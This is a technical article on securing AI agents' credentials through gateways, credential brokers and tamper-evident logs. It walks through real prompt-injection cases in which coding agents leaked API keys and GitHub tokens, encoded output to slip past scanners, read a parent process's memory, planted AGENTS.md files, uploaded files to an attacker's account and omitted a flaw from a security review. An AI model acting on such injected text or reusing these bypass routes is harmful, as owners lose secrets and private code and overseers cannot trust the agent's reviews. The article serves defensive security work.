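# Gateway-Brokered Credentials and Tamper-Evident Audit Logs for AI Agents

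## What an agent runtime holds, and how text can misdirect it

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, together with the program that runs it. People use agents to repair code, answer email and sort support requests, and most of that work involves outside services that require proof of permission. This is usually a credential, a secret such as an API key or an access token. In the simplest set-up, the agent's owner puts the credential in the agent runtime, the program and machine environment that feed the model its context and carry out its tool calls. But an agent also reads text from strangers, and the model may follow instructions in that text.

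One response is to move the real credentials out of the agent's environment and into a gateway, a separate process that the agent's external calls pass through. The gateway can add the credentials to each call and keep a record of the call. The record is tamper-evident if it is built so that someone can detect later changes, though it does not prevent them. How much a gateway helps depends on what the agent would hold without one.

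### One tool call, from model output to GitHub

An agent might label incoming issues (bug reports or requests) on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. It reads each new issue and attaches a label such as "bug" or "enhancement". Anyone with an account can usually file an issue against a public repository.

The model can do neither of these things itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation. For the sorting agent the sequence goes like this:

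1. The runtime sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, each with a schema that gives the tool's name and the arguments it takes.
2. The model's output contains a tool request, for instance to read issue 42 in a certain repository.
3. The runtime extracts the arguments, attaches the credential and calls GitHub.
4. The runtime copies GitHub's reply, including whatever the stranger wrote in the issue, into a result block, and sends the model the whole conversation again with that block added.
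5. The model's next output asks for the label "bug" on issue 42. The runtime makes that call too, and the loop runs on until the model's output contains no further tool request.

The labelling call is an ordinary web request. In the form that GitHub's *REST API endpoints for labels* gives for it, shortened here, it looks like this:

```
POST /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues/42/labels
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN

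{"labels": ["bug"]}
```

The repository, the issue number and the label came from the model. The second line came from the runtime. So the model need never see the token: as Anthropic describes it, the model receives the schema and the result, and not the code in between. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs that code on its own servers.)

The token is still close by. Many developers install an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol, instead of writing their own tools. For its own MCP server, GitHub (2026) advises users to store the token in an environment variable (a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts) or in a small text file called .env, and to refer to it from the configuration file. Some applications, such as the code editor Windsurf, require the token itself in the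 configuration file, so GitHub also advises users to restrict who can read that file and to keep tokens out of version control. Either way, the process that writes the request header holds a working copy of the token in memory.

An agent with a general-purpose tool can reach any of these places. If the sorting agent can also run shell commands, it can print the files and variables that hold the token, unless the runtime has blocked access to them. The token then comes back as a tool result and stays in the model's context like any other text. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agent security, endorsed the advice not to expose home directories, login keys or cloud credentials to the runtime at all.

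### What the token permits, and for how long

An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a customer and checks on each request. It commonly stays valid until someone revokes it. With OAuth, a standard for delegated access, the owner of an account approves a program's request, and the program exchanges that approval for an access token at an authorization server. The program then presents the token to the service and never receives the owner's password. The example token in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) expires after 3,600 seconds.

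That specification covers bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key, and a service that receives a valid bearer token cannot tell from the token whether the owner's program or a thief sent it. Most API keys work the same way.

Scope and expiry limit what someone can do with a lost token. Scope is the set of actions the token permits, and expiry is when it stops working. Jones and Hardt specify that a service should answer an expired token with error code 401 and a token whose scope is too narrow with 403.

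OAuth scopes can restrict the sorting agent only coarsely. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* lists no scope for issues alone. The nearest, "repo", grants full access to public and private repositories, including the right to change code. A variant restricts the token to public repositories but still allows changes to code. GitHub gives "repo" as the required scope for both the issue-reading and the issue-writing tool of its MCP server. An agent that only attaches labels can therefore hold a token that lets it rewrite its owner's software, provided the owner has that authority, since a scope never adds to the user's own permissions.

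GitHub users can create two kinds of personal access token by hand. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a "classic" token can access every repository in the organizations its owner has access to, as well as all of the owner's personal repositories. A fine-grained token is much better suited to the job, because the labelling call needs only write permission for issues or for pull requests (proposed code changes). This permission is still broader than the task requires, since GitHub says it also lets the token's holder delete a label from the repository altogether.

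GitHub recommends that users set an expiry date for their tokens. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, the company automatically revokes a token when it expires, when someone pushes it to a public repository or public gist (a shared snippet), or when it has gone unused for a year. A thief who has a token with no expiry date can avoid automatic revocation by keeping the token private and using it occasionally.

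### Instructions that arrive as data

Prompt injection occurs when someone without authority places text in a model's input and the model follows it as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker writes to the model, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system but leaves text where the system will later read it. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, lists documents, web pages, tickets, logs and tool outputs among the places where such text can appear. A GitHub issue is one such ticket, and it reaches the sorting agent inside a tool result at step 4 above.

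A model may follow instructions in the issue it was only asked to sort. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases long ago. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can write text that the database executes. A parameterised query prevents this by delivering the text in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such slot. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both a recruiter's instruction to score a CV and a hidden line in the CV asking for approval. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give instructions priority over anything in the data. These measures make a successful attack less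 likely, but they do not create a boundary that the system enforces.

His statement that there is no distinction "under the hood" may go a little too far. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes, simple classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity, could tell instructions from data even when the content and format changed. But the signal the probes could read was not the same as one that governs what the agent does next. To study what governs the agent's actions, the researchers altered the internal activity directly during simulated attacks. Edits just before the agent's action, or at the injected text, reduced the attacks' success, while edits at random positions did little. In longer runs of one model family, Qwen, single edits had less effect in the later layers. This work is promising, but for someone who has to decide today whether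 to leave a token in the runtime, it supports the practical half of David C's argument: a model may register that a sentence is data and still act on it.

### Hardy's compiler

This kind of failure is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave its compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, SYSX, so that it could record statistics on which language features people used. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. The compiler let each user name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

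Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to name such files. It could refuse SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then every new sensitive file would require another change to the compiler. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to need fourteen "ands" and "ors".

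Hardy located the fault in how authority was attached to the request. The compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the permission on its home directory, and it "had no way of expressing" which one it meant to use for a given file. It passed only a file name, and the operating system applied whatever authority it could find. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, and could not get the compiler to write there by giving only the file's name.

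Security engineers now use "confused deputy" for any program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The sorting agent fits this definition because its authority comes from the owner's token, but whoever filed the issue provides part of its direction. The runtime attaches the same token to every request, regardless of which text prompted it.

This problem is harder to fix in an agent than in the compiler. The compiler used separate code to write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could give each piece its own capability. A model generates each tool request from its whole context, and no line of code marks whether the request serves the owner or the stranger. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks the risk may never go away entirely. He advises assuming that an attacker can do whatever direct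 access to the agent's tools would allow, and constraining the tools with ordinary deterministic code.

He also cites a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken strictly, the rule would prevent the sorting agent from labeling issues, since a stranger who files an issue normally has no right to label it. The owner has to grant the agent some authority beyond the stranger's and decide how little is enough.

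### Hashes, signatures and keyed fingerprints

The owner also needs reliable records to establish what an agent did, because limits on its authority do not show this. Three cryptographic tools provide most of that reliability.

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an entirely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A hash stored beside a record can reveal accidental changes but not forgery, because computing a hash needs no secret key and a forger who alters the record can replace its hash too. The log designs that detect such forgery link the hashes together and keep a copy where the forger cannot change it.

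The signer computes a digital signature from a message using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A successful check shows that the message has not changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that its content was true.

An HMAC is a keyed fingerprint that both parties to an exchange can compute because they share one secret key. With H for the hash function, m for the message and K for the key, padded to a set length, the formula is

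HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m)),

where a and b are fixed public constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit and ‖ joins them end to end. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares. HMACs are fast, but either party could have produced any given one, so an HMAC can satisfy the receiver that a message is authentic without proving to an outsider which of the two wrote it. A signature does prove that, as long as only the signer has the private key.

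### Three harms, three questions

If an attacker files an issue with hidden instructions and the sorting agent follows them, three things can go wrong. A defence against one may not prevent the others.

The attacker can steal the credential with instructions that tell the agent to print its token and post it in a public comment. He can then use the token from his own machine until it expires or someone revokes it. Researchers have carried out such attacks on real coding agents that held keys. If a gateway keeps the token out of the runtime, the agent cannot print it.

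The attacker can also misuse the token through the agent without learning it. The instructions might tell the agent to close every open issue or, if the token has broad enough permissions, to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. A gateway that attaches the real credential to any well-formed call will attach it to these calls too, unless it has rules about which calls to allow.

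David C recommends logging enough detail to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call, partly because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed calls can reveal the attack. If the log is a plain file on the agent's own machine, an agent that can run shell commands can edit or delete it. A tamper-evident log would expose the edit, but it would not stop a malicious call or show one that was never logged.

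Any arrangement can be judged by what the agent holds, what it can cause to happen, and what anyone can prove afterwards. The sorting agent, in the ordinary set-up with a "repo" token in an environment variable, a shell tool and a local log, does badly on all three. The token works for anyone who has it, and it lets the agent change any code that the token's owner can change. Afterwards, GitHub's records may show that a request arrived with the owner's token, but the only account of which text led to that request is in a file that the agent could have rewritten.

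## Keys in the agent's environment: the Comment and Control attacks

Maintainers of software projects often let an agent run unattended. On GitHub they usually do this through GitHub Actions, a service that starts a temporary machine, called a runner, when something happens in a repository. The runner follows the steps in a workflow file that the maintainers wrote. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes ready-made components that add a language model to such a workflow, where the model may edit files, run shell commands, post comments and apply labels. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted workflow files on GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 that refer to Anthropic's component, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

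For this work, the runner needs at least an API key for the model's provider and a GitHub token that lets the agent comment or change code. Both credentials are normally on the runner with the agent.

### Three agents, one pattern

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on this arrangement, which he called Comment and Control. The name is a play on "command and control", the channel an intruder uses to direct machines he has broken into. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan's write-up, reprinted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), covers three agents.

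Claude Code Security Review uses Anthropic's model to check pull requests for security flaws. It pasted the title of each pull request into the prompt, so anyone who opened a pull request wrote part of the model's instructions. The program set no limits on the model's tools, and the commands the model ran inherited every environment variable, including the Anthropic API key and the GitHub token. The title of Guan's pull request led the model to read these variables and report them as a "security finding", which the program posted as a comment on the pull request. The same text went into the workflow's log, where few people would notice it.

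Google's Gemini CLI Action put an issue's title, body and comments into the prompt. The agent publicly posted its own Gemini API key on the issue page.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was better defended. It starts work on an issue only after somebody assigns the issue to it, and GitHub had added three protections around the model. Guan hid his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub's web page does not display, so the person who assigned it saw only a harmless request. He then got past each protection:

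- GitHub removed sensitive variables from the shell in which the agent's commands ran. The parent process and the MCP server still held them, and the shell could read the memory of both.
- A scanner checked the agent's work for strings that looked like tokens before it left the runner. The agent encoded its output first, and the scanner no longer recognised them.
- A firewall allowed connections only to approved addresses. GitHub was one of them, because the agent has to deliver its code there.

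Four credentials left the runner as a file in an ordinary pull request. The attacker did not need their own server to receive the secrets in any of the three cases.

GitHub's default settings limit the first attack. Strangers usually submit a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the repository, and by default GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that such a pull request starts. Maintainers can choose a trigger that supplies the secrets, and Guan says some do, but he gives no count. The default does not protect agents that respond to issues.

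Guan's claim to the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across several vendors is debatable. Daelman had already described the combination of untrusted text, agents and build secrets in *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 post for Aikido Security that covered tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. He reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. Google's Gemini CLI repository was also affected, and Google patched it within four days.

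### What the vendors changed

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale and paid Guan $100. It told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic then blocked the one command he had used to list processes and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objects that another common command retrieves the same information. He recommends that maintainers permit only a short list of tools instead of blocking specific ones.

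Google accepted the Gemini report and paid $1,337. Guan mentions no specific fix in his write-up. GitHub at first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had built a filter to prevent exactly this leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500. It called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

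*Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, published by VibecodedThis, reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track a flaw. A maintainer who relied on those notices would have had no prompt to update. Anthropic's fix, the most concrete of the three, left the key in the same place.

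### How often the attacks work: GitInject

Guan's demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but provide little evidence of how often it works or against which models. GitInject, a test framework by Isbarov and colleagues, provides some of that evidence. For each run, it creates a new GitHub repository, installs a real workflow and submits a malicious pull request or issue. When the workflow finishes, GitInject checks GitHub's records for the result, such as a token in a comment, and deletes the repository. The simulated attacker can submit text and files but has no write access, and no maintainer approves the run beforehand.

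The researchers tested five workflows: two for Claude and one each for Codex, Gemini, and Cline, another coding agent. They used the vendors' published configurations, except that they changed the Gemini workflow's trigger so that pull requests from forks could reach repository secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning.

They devised eleven attacks and tried each one on the workflows where it made sense, which gave 23 combinations. In 15 of these the attack succeeded against at least one model. The breakdown by purpose is more useful than the total:

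| Purpose of the attack | Combinations tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

The researchers ran each attack five times on each model, and it worked either every time or never. With so few runs, a model that resisted all five could still fail up to 43% of the time, the researchers calculate.

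Where the attacker placed the instructions made a large difference. Leaving aside the billing attack, six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every instruction placed in the body of a pull request or issue, the kind of route Guan had used. But seven of the nine obeyed instructions placed in a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Projects use these files to describe their conventions to an agent, and the agent runtime loads them as the owner's instructions. The workflow copied the attacker's version of the file from the pull request the agent was about to review.

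Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models tested, also resisted the configuration files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model tested, followed them. Isbarov and colleagues warn that two such attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. They reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing, so any of these results may have changed since.

The attacks also depended on where the workflow stored its secrets. A standard GitHub step that copies the repository onto the runner also writes the GitHub token, lightly encoded, into a settings file there, so an agent that can read files can read the token. Three existing benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools lack this file, which helps explain why they missed so many attacks. Of 14 attacks that worked in the researchers' live runs on GitHub, the best benchmark missed ten and the other two missed all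 14.

### Novee's attacks on the vendors' own repositories

Isbarov and colleagues attacked only repositories they had created. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, targeted the repositories where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their agents. He presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the flaws were present in the vendors' default configurations.

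In an interview for Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged described several rounds in which he reported a way to extract secrets, Anthropic closed it, and he used the patch to work out where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets without any connection to a server of his own. According to the trade publication SC Media, one of the Claude Code flaws involved the agent encoding stolen data in its requests to an attacker-controlled repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

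The attack on Gemini CLI used the configuration that Google recommends for untrusted input. The runtime did not enforce the operator's restriction on the agent when a command ran. The agent could then read the environment of its parent process, as in the Copilot attack, and take a GitHub token. An attacker could have used this token to alter Gemini CLI's main repository and so reach everyone who installs the program, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026). The flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10.

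Meged took no credential in the attack on OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI used Codex to find duplicate issues, in a workflow where one run followed another in the same folder. Codex protects certain files from changes, but a mistake in the rules let the first run create an AGENTS.md file, which the second run would load as trusted instructions.

Mynavi News reports that all three vendors had fixed the flaws before Novee published them. Meged thinks the fixes leave a deeper problem. He told Help Net Security that prompt injection delivered the attacks, but "the actual vulnerabilities were in how the harness [the agent runtime] made trust decisions". One rule approves a command because it looks safe, another publishes the output by default, and together they leak a key. He adds that paying a bounty for each bypass encourages vendors to treat each one as an isolated bug. Google has since deprecated Gemini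 CLI, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), which concerns a different flaw.

### Stealing a key and misusing an agent

A thief who has the key can use it without the agent until it expires or someone revokes it. The maintainers' limits on the agent's tools do not apply to him, and nothing he does appears in the workflow's log. If the key leaked through a public comment, other people may have copied it too.

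An attacker who only misuses the agent needs a new pull request or issue for each attempt, and the model has to follow the instructions in it. The maintainers can end the attacker's access by switching the workflow off.

In GitInject's billing attack, the attacker submits a pull request of the maximum length and induces a long reply. In the Claude workflow, each attempt cost the owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused. To cost the owner $100, the attacker would need about 90 pull requests, all visible. With a stolen API key, he could spend the same amount from his own machine in one sitting, if the account's limits allowed it.

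The gap is narrower for some credentials. GitHub issues the standard workflow token for a single job, and a thief must use it before the job ends. The model providers' API keys have no such limit built in. The effects of misuse can also outlast the attacker's access, for instance if a maintainer merges a flaw that the agent failed to report.

Removing the real credentials from the runner would therefore have stopped some of these attacks and not others. GitHub has designed workflows that keep secrets away from the agent, and other gateways give it a placeholder and substitute the real key in transit. Under either arrangement, the reported attacks would divide roughly as follows:

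| Attack | What the attacker gained | With the real credential outside the runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, all three agents | API keys and GitHub tokens | The theft fails |
| GitInject's credential thefts | API key and GitHub tokens | The theft fails |
| Novee on Claude Code and Gemini CLI | Keys, tokens and, for Claude Code, the ability to run commands | The theft fails, but the attacker can still run commands |
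| Novee on Codex | Control over the next agent run | Still works |
| GitInject's listing of private repositories | Names of private repositories | Works if the gateway permits the request |
| GitInject's billing attack | A higher bill for the owner | Works unless something limits spending |
| GitInject's manipulated reviews | A favourable review of flawed code | Still works |

Isbarov and colleagues tested a small version of this change, a one-line workflow setting that stops GitHub's copying step from leaving the token on disk. The setting blocked three of the nine attacks that arrived by pull request, all of them token thefts, and the agent still completed all five of its legitimate test tasks. The Gemini key theft still worked because that key was stored elsewhere. The billing attack and four manipulated reviews also still worked because they didn't need a secret.

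The attack that listed private repositories shows that keeping a token out of the agent's environment is not enough if the agent can still use the token's authority. Cline ran an ordinary GitHub command under the owner's login and posted the result where anyone could read it. The attack would still succeed behind a gateway that attached the token to every well-formed request, but it would fail if the agent had no authority to list those repositories. Similarly, Copilot leaked secrets through a pull request, which the agent has to be able to create. Even with no secrets to take, an injected instruction could have used a pull request to send out private code.

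The manipulated reviews are even harder for a gateway to catch. In one, the attacker submitted a security module with a subtle flaw and a configuration file telling the reviewer that another team handled that kind of code. Claude left the flaw out of its review comment, though it had reported the flaw when the file was missing. The harm came from that omission. Claude stole nothing, and its only outside call was to post the comment, as it was supposed to do.

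## Replacing placeholders with real keys in transit: Agent Vault and OpenShell

A credential broker is the part of a gateway that keeps the real credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the design that Infisical and NVIDIA offer, the agent's environment contains a worthless placeholder string instead of a key. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key after the request leaves the agent.

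Infisical, which sells software for storing companies' secrets, released a broker called Agent Vault as an open-source research preview in April 2026. It followed this with a commercial product, Agent Proxy, which it has since deprecated in favour of a new Agent Vault that is still in preview. All three are web proxies that work in much the same way. Infisical describes the encryption most fully for Agent Proxy.

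### One labelling call through a broker

Suppose the sorting agent puts the label "bug" on issue 42 again, but its owner has moved the GitHub token to a broker on another machine. In the agent runtime, the environment variable GITHUB_TOKEN now contains only `__github_token__`, the placeholder in Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*. A second variable, HTTPS_PROXY, gives the broker's address. Many command-line tools and programming libraries read this variable and send their web requests there, so the agent's code needs no change. The call then goes as follows:

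1. The runtime writes the labelling request, with the placeholder in the Authorization header.
2. Its HTTP client connects to the broker and asks for api.github.com. The client also presents a token that identifies the agent to the broker. According to Infisical, Agent Proxy answers with error code 407 if this token is missing or invalid.
3. The broker presents a certificate for api.github.com that the agent's machine trusts. The client therefore encrypts the request to the broker, which can decrypt it.
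4. The broker compares the host and path with its rules, finds the rule for api.github.com and loads the real token into memory.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the real token.
6. It opens a second encrypted connection, checks GitHub's own certificate and sends the request on.
7. GitHub adds the label and replies. The broker logs the call and returns the reply to the agent.

Only one line of the request changes on the way:

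```
Agent to broker:    Authorization: Bearer __github_token__
Broker to GitHub:   Authorization: Bearer TOKEN
```

Infisical says Agent Vault records each request's method, host, path, status code, matching rule and outcome, which here would be "brokered". An investigator could learn from these fields that the agent labelled issue 42, but not which label it used or which text led it to do so.

Infisical advises customers to run the broker on a separate machine from the agent. Two containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, so an attacker with a single kernel exploit could get from the agent to the keys. The broker should still be nearby, because an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row and each one passes through the broker.

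### How the broker reads encrypted traffic

Web traffic normally travels under TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. The server presents a certificate that links its name to its public key, and the client accepts it only if an authority it trusts has signed it. An ordinary proxy can forward the encrypted bytes but cannot read or change the headers in them. The broker's operator therefore adds another authority to the trusted list on the agent's machine, which lets the broker produce an acceptable certificate for any host the agent requests. Fishner describes a similar broker in *How OneCLI Secures AI Agent API Keys Without Code Changes* and notes that corporate inspection equipment works the same way.

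In Agent Proxy, the new certificate authority's private key stays on Infisical's server. Each proxy gets a seven-day intermediate certificate, which it uses to sign 24-hour certificates for individual hosts. Infisical's launcher sets six environment variables on the agent's machine, because Node.js, Git, curl and other programs look for trusted authorities in different places. A program that ignores these settings will reject the broker's certificate, and its calls will fail.

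Interception also gives the broker a readable copy of everything it handles, including private code in GitHub's replies. That makes broker software an attractive target. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway program, in March 2026.

### Headers, placeholders and signatures

Infisical's *Proxied Services* describes two ways to insert a key. With header rewriting, the broker sets the header itself and overwrites whatever the agent put there, so the agent needs no placeholder. With substitution, the broker replaces every occurrence of the placeholder in the request with the real key.

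Substitution suits services that expect the key somewhere other than a header. Telegram, for example, requires a bot's token in the web address. A placeholder also satisfies software that checks for a key before making a call. According to Infisical, agents often refuse to make a request without a realistic-looking key.

Agent Proxy forwards compressed bodies and bodies over 10 MiB without replacing placeholders in them. If the key belongs in such a body, the service gets the placeholder and rejects the call, which is inconvenient for the owner but does not leak the key. Agent Proxy also does not support WebSocket, a protocol for lasting two-way connections.

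Signed requests need a different method. With SigV4, which Amazon's cloud services use, the client signs a request by computing an HMAC with its secret key, then sends the signature instead of the key. An agent with a placeholder would compute the HMAC from the placeholder, so the broker would find no placeholder for the secret key in the request to replace. The broker has to recompute the signature with the real key. OpenShell can do this, and NVIDIA says it works with curl and Amazon's Python library.

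### What OpenShell gives the agent

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes, closed-off environments whose network traffic leaves through a proxy. It stores credentials outside the sandbox in records called "providers". NVIDIA has not always described the arrangement clearly. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026) says that the agent "receives the credentials as environment variables" but that agent code never handles the real values. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (2026) says the keys are not in environment variables the agent can read directly.

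According to NVIDIA's technical documentation, *Providers*, OpenShell sets the usual environment variable, such as GITHUB_TOKEN, to a placeholder when the sandbox starts. An agent that prints the variable sees only the placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real token immediately before forwarding a request.

Model calls can take another route. The agent sends them to a special address, inference.local, and a router outside the sandbox strips any credential the agent supplied and adds the real one. The two routes differ in what they leave in the agent's hands:

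| Route | What the agent holds | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider credential, such as a GitHub token | A placeholder | Make any call that both the network policy and the credential's own rule allow |
| Model calls through inference.local | No real key for the model | Send prompts at the owner's expense |

The table is accurate only if the agent cannot reach the place where the real values are stored. According to NVIDIA's documentation in one copy of OpenShell's repository, they are in the memory of the sandbox supervisor, the process that starts the agent's programs. Guan took Copilot's credentials from the memory of a parent process. OpenShell's protection therefore depends on both what is in the environment variables and how well the sandbox keeps the agent's programs away from the supervisor's memory. Neither Infisical's introduction nor NVIDIA's *Providers* reports an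 attempt to break this separation.

### Keys inserted in the wrong place

An injected instruction might tell the agent to send `__github_token__` to the attacker's server. If the broker replaces the placeholder in every outgoing request, the attacker would receive the real token.

This was possible in an earlier version of OpenShell. In an edition with sample logs from May 2026, NVIDIA's *Providers v2* lists as future work a rule about which requests may receive a credential. Only the network policy restricted the key's use, so the proxy could have inserted it in a request to any host the policy allowed.

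According to the current documentation, OpenShell requires a request to match both the network policy and the stored credential's own list of hosts, ports and paths. The standard list for a GitHub token covers api.github.com and github.com. If the policy also allows uploads.example.com and the agent sends the placeholder there, the proxy returns a 403 error with the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch`.

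Even the right host can be the wrong place, because GitHub publishes much of what it receives. An attacker could get the agent to post a comment on a public issue with this content:

```
{"body": "__github_token__"}
```

If the rule for api.github.com includes request bodies, the broker will replace a placeholder in the body with the real token, and GitHub will display it. Infisical's introductory article says that the broker swaps the placeholder "wherever it appears in the outbound request", but its *Proxied Services* specifies that the administrator chooses whether Agent Proxy searches the path, query, headers or body. Infisical calls this choice "the security boundary". OpenShell does not replace placeholders in bodies unless the operator turns this on for a particular endpoint.

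Some services need this setting. According to NVIDIA, the Hermes agent sends its key for the Tavily search service in the request body. The setting is less dangerous with Tavily than with GitHub, because a search service does not normally publish its customers' queries.

A small open-source library documented on cljdoc has stricter rules. For each key, the operator lists the permitted domains, parts of the request and header names, and the library refuses the whole request if the placeholder appears anywhere else. The sorting agent needs the placeholder permitted only in the Authorization header of requests to api.github.com.

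### Keys that come back in a reply

A service may also repeat the key in its reply, for instance in an error message that quotes the request. OpenShell does not rewrite replies, so the agent would receive the real key.

When dangtony98, who works at Infisical, presented Agent Vault on Hacker News, one commenter asked whether it would strip a token that came back this way. Another pointed out that some services let a client exchange one token for a new one, which arrives in the response body.

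The library on cljdoc searches replies for real keys and masks them. The *Policy Reference* for agentsh, a tool that applies rules to agents' actions, includes a setting for the same purpose. But such a filter can only find values it already has, so it would miss a token the service has just issued and could miss a key returned in encoded form.

OpenShell handles token exchange better because its gateway can obtain the fresh token itself and keep the secrets needed for the exchange outside the sandbox. The agent then has no reason to call the exchange address, so the owner can leave it off the list of permitted addresses.

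### Is there really nothing to exfiltrate?

Infisical says that with its products "there is nothing for an injected instruction to exfiltrate", because the agent's context, environment and files contain no real credential. If the broker inserts keys only where they belong, the claim is fair for those keys, and the Comment and Control attacks would have yielded placeholders. But keys are not the only thing worth stealing, and the agent still has one working credential.

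That credential is the agent's own token for the broker. In Agent Vault it belongs to a session, which the owner can set to last 30 minutes, eight hours, a week or indefinitely. Infisical says in its Agent Proxy documentation that a leaked agent token cannot fetch a secret and can only route traffic through services the agent could already reach. That access may be enough for an attacker who wants to use the owner's GitHub account. On Hacker News, dangtony98 agreed that someone with access to the proxy could send requests through it and get data back. He called data theft a related but different problem from credential theft, and claimed to have solved only credential theft.

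The stolen token is still less useful to a thief than a GitHub token, because the thief has to reach the broker, which Infisical tells customers to keep on a private network. The owner can also revoke the session, which cuts off running agents within 60 seconds by default.

An attacker who misdirects the agent does not need this token, because the broker authenticates every call that its rules permit. Agent Vault lets the owner restrict a service to certain HTTP methods and path prefixes. For the sorting agent, the owner could permit only GET and POST requests to paths that begin with /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues. This would keep the agent out of other repositories and prevent it from deleting labels, which GitHub's narrowest suitable permission allows.

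But the agent could still post comments. GitHub's path for a comment on issue 42 is /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues/42/comments, and the path for a label differs only in the last word. Since the issue number comes before that word, a rule that matches only the start of the path cannot allow labels on every issue while forbidding comments. The owner would need a wildcard in the middle of the path, as in agentsh's example rules for GitHub. Even then, the attacker could make the agent apply the wrong labels.

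### The attacker's key on a permitted service

An agent can leak data without using any of its owner's credentials. PromptArmor demonstrated this in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, its agent for office work, as a research preview. On 14 January, Willison (2026) drew attention to the attack in a piece of the same title.

Cowork ran code in a virtual machine that could reach only a few outside addresses, including Anthropic's API. In the demonstration, the user connected a folder of confidential property files, then uploaded a document that appeared to contain instructions for analysing them. The document also contained an injected instruction in tiny white letters on a white background.

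The agent followed the instructions in the hidden text and uploaded the largest file it could find to Anthropic's file service, using an API key the attacker had included. The file went to the attacker's Anthropic account, and nobody had to approve the upload.

PromptArmor showed this attack with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way in another test. Johann Rehberger had earlier reported the underlying flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing changes to the virtual machine after the Cowork report.

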